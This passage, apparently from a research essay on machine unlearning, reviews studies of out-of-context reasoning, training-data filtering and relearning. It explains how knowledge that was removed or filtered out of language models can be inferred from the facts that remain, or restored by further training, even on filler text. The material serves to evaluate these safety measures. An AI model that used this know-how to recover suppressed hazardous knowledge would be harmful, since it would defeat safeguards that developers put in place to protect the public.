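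The choice of anchors may matter less than the idea suggests. When Dahal and colleagues replaced 80% of them with random entities, retention of unrelated facts barely changed, from 0.882 to 0.894, and forgetting on multi-step questions improved from 0.223 to 0.355. In this test, though, NEDS hardly removed the targets, with a score of 0.062 on direct questions. That is hard to reconcile with the perfect 1.000 for the same Llama model in the main results. The 1.000 is also hard to reconcile with another of their measurements, in which the unlearned Llama still gave the target answers an average probability of 0.786, down from 0.943.

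Anchoring and cutting would work better together than either alone. The cut determines which neighbors to remove, and the anchors can then protect the others. In the family example, with the confidences above, the forget set would contain *t*, *m* and the marriage. The anchors could include Xavier's fatherhood, Camila's job and her birthplace.

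## Reconstruction from training data that never states the target

The minimum cut removes supporting facts that a model can state one at a time. But a model may also learn something that no training document states and no short chain of facts supports. For example, if developers delete every dangerous recipe from the training data, a model might still reconstruct one from the remaining descriptions of standard laboratory methods.

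*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses *out-of-context reasoning* for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the steps don't appear in its context window (the prompt and what the model has written so far). The reasoning may happen inside the network as it computes an answer, or gradually during training.

The simplest cases are deductions. If we ask a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and don't let it write out its reasoning, it may answer "Camilo José Cela". It has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with that year's winner. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, measured how often this works for three large open models, using facts from Wikidata that each model knew. The models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, and four facts at most 12% of the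 time. When the prompt supplied the facts, they combined two facts every time.

This weakness gives a removed fact little protection, because a model allowed to write out its reasoning can recall the separate facts and then combine them. The figures for answering from memory may also be too high, since a training document could have stated the combined fact. Zhang and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by using an artificial corpus in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, answered almost none of their two-step questions when the linking person or thing had appeared in no two-step training example.

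### The unknown city

Deductions like these rest on a few facts that someone could list. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied inductive cases, where the evidence is spread over thousands of documents. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on 5,045 short questions and answers about each. Nearly all of these gave the distance or direction between the coded city and one of 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. The researchers shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and rounded it, so that it would not exactly match a figure the model had memorized.

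They then asked which city the code name stood for, with none of the distances in the prompt. Over ten training runs, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had learned. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighboring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

GPT-3.5 had probably worked out the cities during training. A copy that had not been trained on the distances did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of them in its prompt and allowed no written reasoning.

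The experiment made the task easier by including a standing instruction that each code stood for a real city and by using five famous cities. Even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities, GPT-3.5 misidentified Ankara as Istanbul. It also had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The model seems to have used the distances mainly to choose among answers that were already likely. This is mildly reassuring for privacy, because no one would consider the name of Camila's child a likely answer in advance.

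The other four tasks gave mixed results:

| Task | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | single flips of two fair and two biased coins | all models preferred a bias of 80% to one of 70%, but those trained on 80% usually did so more strongly |
| Functions | single inputs and outputs of 19 functions | GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple functions, but not *x* + 5 |
| Mixture of functions | outputs of two functions, with no name for either | GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly |
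| Parity | whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80% |

The failures are hard to predict. GPT-3.5 could not state *x* + 5, but it correctly defined *x* − 1 about 65% of the time, and in a separate experiment it could state *x* + 883. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

Treutlein and colleagues thought models from 2023 and early 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning. Nobody seems to have repeated the city task on current models.

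### Inferring an explanation

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested GPT-4o on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. They trained it on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors. The researchers then put sample answers in one of the three styles in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model for its name.

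GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin but mostly failed with the other two chatbots. Seeing answers full of words that began with vowels made it less likely to say "Axolotl". It was better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot, so it had often recognized the pattern without connecting it to the description from training. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in stages on answers with more and more words that began with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions adopted this pattern more strongly than one that had not.

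Models also draw conclusions that do not follow. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied five language models and found that the same mechanism produced both correct and false implications of newly learned facts, because the models associated concepts whether or not they were causally linked. A fixed set of rules, like the four in the family example, therefore poorly describes what a model will infer, since it includes conclusions the model misses and leaves out those it wrongly draws.

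### Many supports, none of them necessary

The city task shows why evidence of this kind is a problem for kernel-based removal. Suppose first that the distances are exact. One distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance settles which of the two is right. Almost any three distances therefore form a kernel of "City 50337 is Paris". With 500 distances, there are

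500 × 499 × 498 / 6 = 20,708,500

such kernels. An incision has to break them all, so it can leave only two distances and must remove the other 498. Yet every single distance is dispensable, and deleting a hundred of them at random would change nothing.

With noisy distances, three are not enough to identify Paris, so the kernels are larger. This reduces the number of distances we must remove, but not by much. If any *k* of *n* items are enough to establish the target and fewer are not, the smallest incision has *n* − *k* + 1 members. Even if it took 20 distances to identify Paris, we would have to remove 481 of the 500.

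DUMIC would probably miss this support altogether. One chain might be that City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago and Paris is about as far from Santiago. Many other places are also that far away, so a sensible judge would reject the chain. It would reject the other 499 chains for the same reason, although all 500 together identify the city.

The coin task is worse, because no number of flips proves that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. The target has no kernels, so by the definition of deep unlearning there is nothing to remove. We need to limit the probability a reasoner can assign to the target instead. Suppose a reasoner knows that the coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time and at first finds the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. If 1,200 of the coin's 1,500 flips in the training data were heads, the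 reasoner is practically certain of 80%. To make it less than 90% sure by deleting flips at random, we would have to delete all but about 85.

Deleting only heads requires fewer deletions. After about 290 are gone, the record supports 70% and 80% equally. But the remaining flips look like those of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, so anyone who had not already ruled out 75% would come to believe something false. Deleting evidence selectively can therefore have the effect of a revision, even though we have added nothing.

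Someone who wanted to hide City 50337 could delete every record that contains the code name. Evidence for a dangerous procedure has no such label, and much of it is in documents that are useful for other purposes. The models may also be worse at using unlabeled evidence. GPT-3.5 did poorly on the mixture task, which gave the hidden functions no names.

### Models trained on filtered data

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes documents about biological threats before training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an attempt to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving their knowledge of biology. It found evidence that models can learn from short passages in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that can only keep or remove whole documents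 must either leave these passages in or discard a lot of useful text with them.

Even a perfect filter would leave the supporting facts in the training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that safe data can still support a harmful task after a filter has removed every harmful sample. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether filtered models infer the missing facts.

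*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It trained small models, with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia. One model's training data excluded the biology articles, and another's also excluded chemistry, medicine and earth science. When the researchers then taught both models biology, the first needed 325 steps and the second 350, so removing the neighboring sciences slowed learning by only about 8%. If the first model had already inferred much of biology from those sciences, we might expect a larger difference. But a model this small may be unable to infer much biology from chemistry, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

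### Teaching back part of what was removed

Further training can also bring back a removed fact. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's performance from before unlearning. This is called *relearning*. The model may have inferred the fact from what it retained and what it has just learned, or unlearning may have left the fact in the model and only made it harder to reach.

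We cannot tell which explanation is right from speed alone. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained on data without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to learn to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. It learned this quickly even though it had never had much medical knowledge to conceal.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a better test using independent facts. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn a set of facts, retaught it most of them, and tested it on the rest. One set consisted of the years of major twentieth-century events. Knowing the year of one event helps very little in dating another, so if the model can again give the years it was not retaught, it must have kept them.

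Most of the untaught facts returned. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on these facts was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same further training. This held for all three unlearning methods in the study, as long as the unlearning had not done much damage to other abilities.

Invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model themselves, gave a different result. With two of the three methods, accuracy returned to less than 35% of the original model's. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same training, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts taught in a brief extra round of training are easier to remove. If so, experiments with invented facts, including Wu and colleagues' experiments with invented families, may make unlearning look more thorough than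 it would be for facts from a model's original training.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They stored birthdays in the first half of a network's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and reteaching some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test could still miss facts if unlearning hid each one in a different part of the network, because uncovering some would not uncover the others.

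The definition of removal behind this test is very strict. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question and U(θ) the model's parameters after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ), *Y*) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity is no help in predicting the other. If we applied this to Camila's child, the model could not keep the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, because its parameters would have been different if her child were someone else. Deeb and Roger avoid this consequence by limiting the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. Their test is therefore good at detecting concealment, but it is not a test of deep unlearning.

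### Hidden facts or kept conditionals?

Relearning looks a lot like what the recovery postulate requires. Let *a* and *b* be statements of two unrelated birthdays, and suppose a reasoner gives up both in an AGM contraction by "*a* or *b*". As in Niederée's counterexample, the reasoner keeps "if *a* or *b*, then *b*", so learning *a* brings back *b*. Deeb and Roger observed the same pattern in relearning.

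The model could also recover *b* because the removal only hid it. In that case, training on almost anything might reveal *b*, whereas a reasoner that has kept only the conditional does not believe *b* until it learns *a* or something else that implies "*a* or *b*". We can therefore compare the two explanations by training the model on material unrelated to the removed facts.

In *BLUR* (2025), a set of relearning tests, relearning was stronger when the new text overlapped more with the removed text, which suggested that relevance mattered. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the more relevant texts had often also given the model more training steps. When the researchers equalized the number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. Meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter about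 as well as passages about Harry Potter did. Filler gives the model no premise from which to infer those answers, so this is strong evidence that they had been concealed.

In their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten invented authors, then tried to recover their full names. Training on other facts about the same ten authors recovered fewer names than training on the names of *different* authors, in questions with the same wording. The unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "the full name of the author is" much more than the names themselves. Once the model had relearned the phrases, it produced the names again. Training on questions with the same wording also changed the parameters in a direction closer to that of training on the removed names, which fits the earlier calculation about gradients. When the researchers used varied wordings during unlearning,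 retraining no longer recovered the names.

They also gave the same further training to a model that had never seen the ten authors. It produced none of the names, which suggests that the unlearned model had not inferred them from the new material. This control is convincing for the questions about different authors but weaker for the facts about the same ten. One of those facts is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and a target question asks for the name of an author born there on a certain date. A person could make a good guess from that, so the control model's failure shows only that it did not use the clue.

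When the facts do support one another, a model retrained without the target may recover it too. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, found this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are simpler models that score how plausible it is that two things stand in a given relation. They propose to subtract the part that a retrained model can infer:

leakage = (rise in the unlearned model) − (rise in the retrained model)

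Each rise is how much higher a model ranks the forgotten facts after the same further training. In one test, an existing unlearning method initially ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. After ordinary training on other true facts, its leakage was about as large as the original reduction in ranking, so most of the apparent removal had been temporary. The researchers' method, designed to account for later training, leaked 46% to 82% less than the strongest existing method, depending on the data and model type.

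This subtraction isolates concealment. Like the retraining standard, though, it does not count what the retained facts still reveal about Camila's child.

None of these experiments rules out kept conditionals altogether. To test for them, researchers could make a model forget that Camila has any children, teach it only that she has a child, and see whether it names Wyatt. As controls, they would need to teach the same fact to a model that had never heard of Wyatt, and teach a second copy of the unlearned model that some other woman has a child. If only the unlearned model named Wyatt, and only after being taught that Camila has a child, it would be behaving as the recovery postulate requires.
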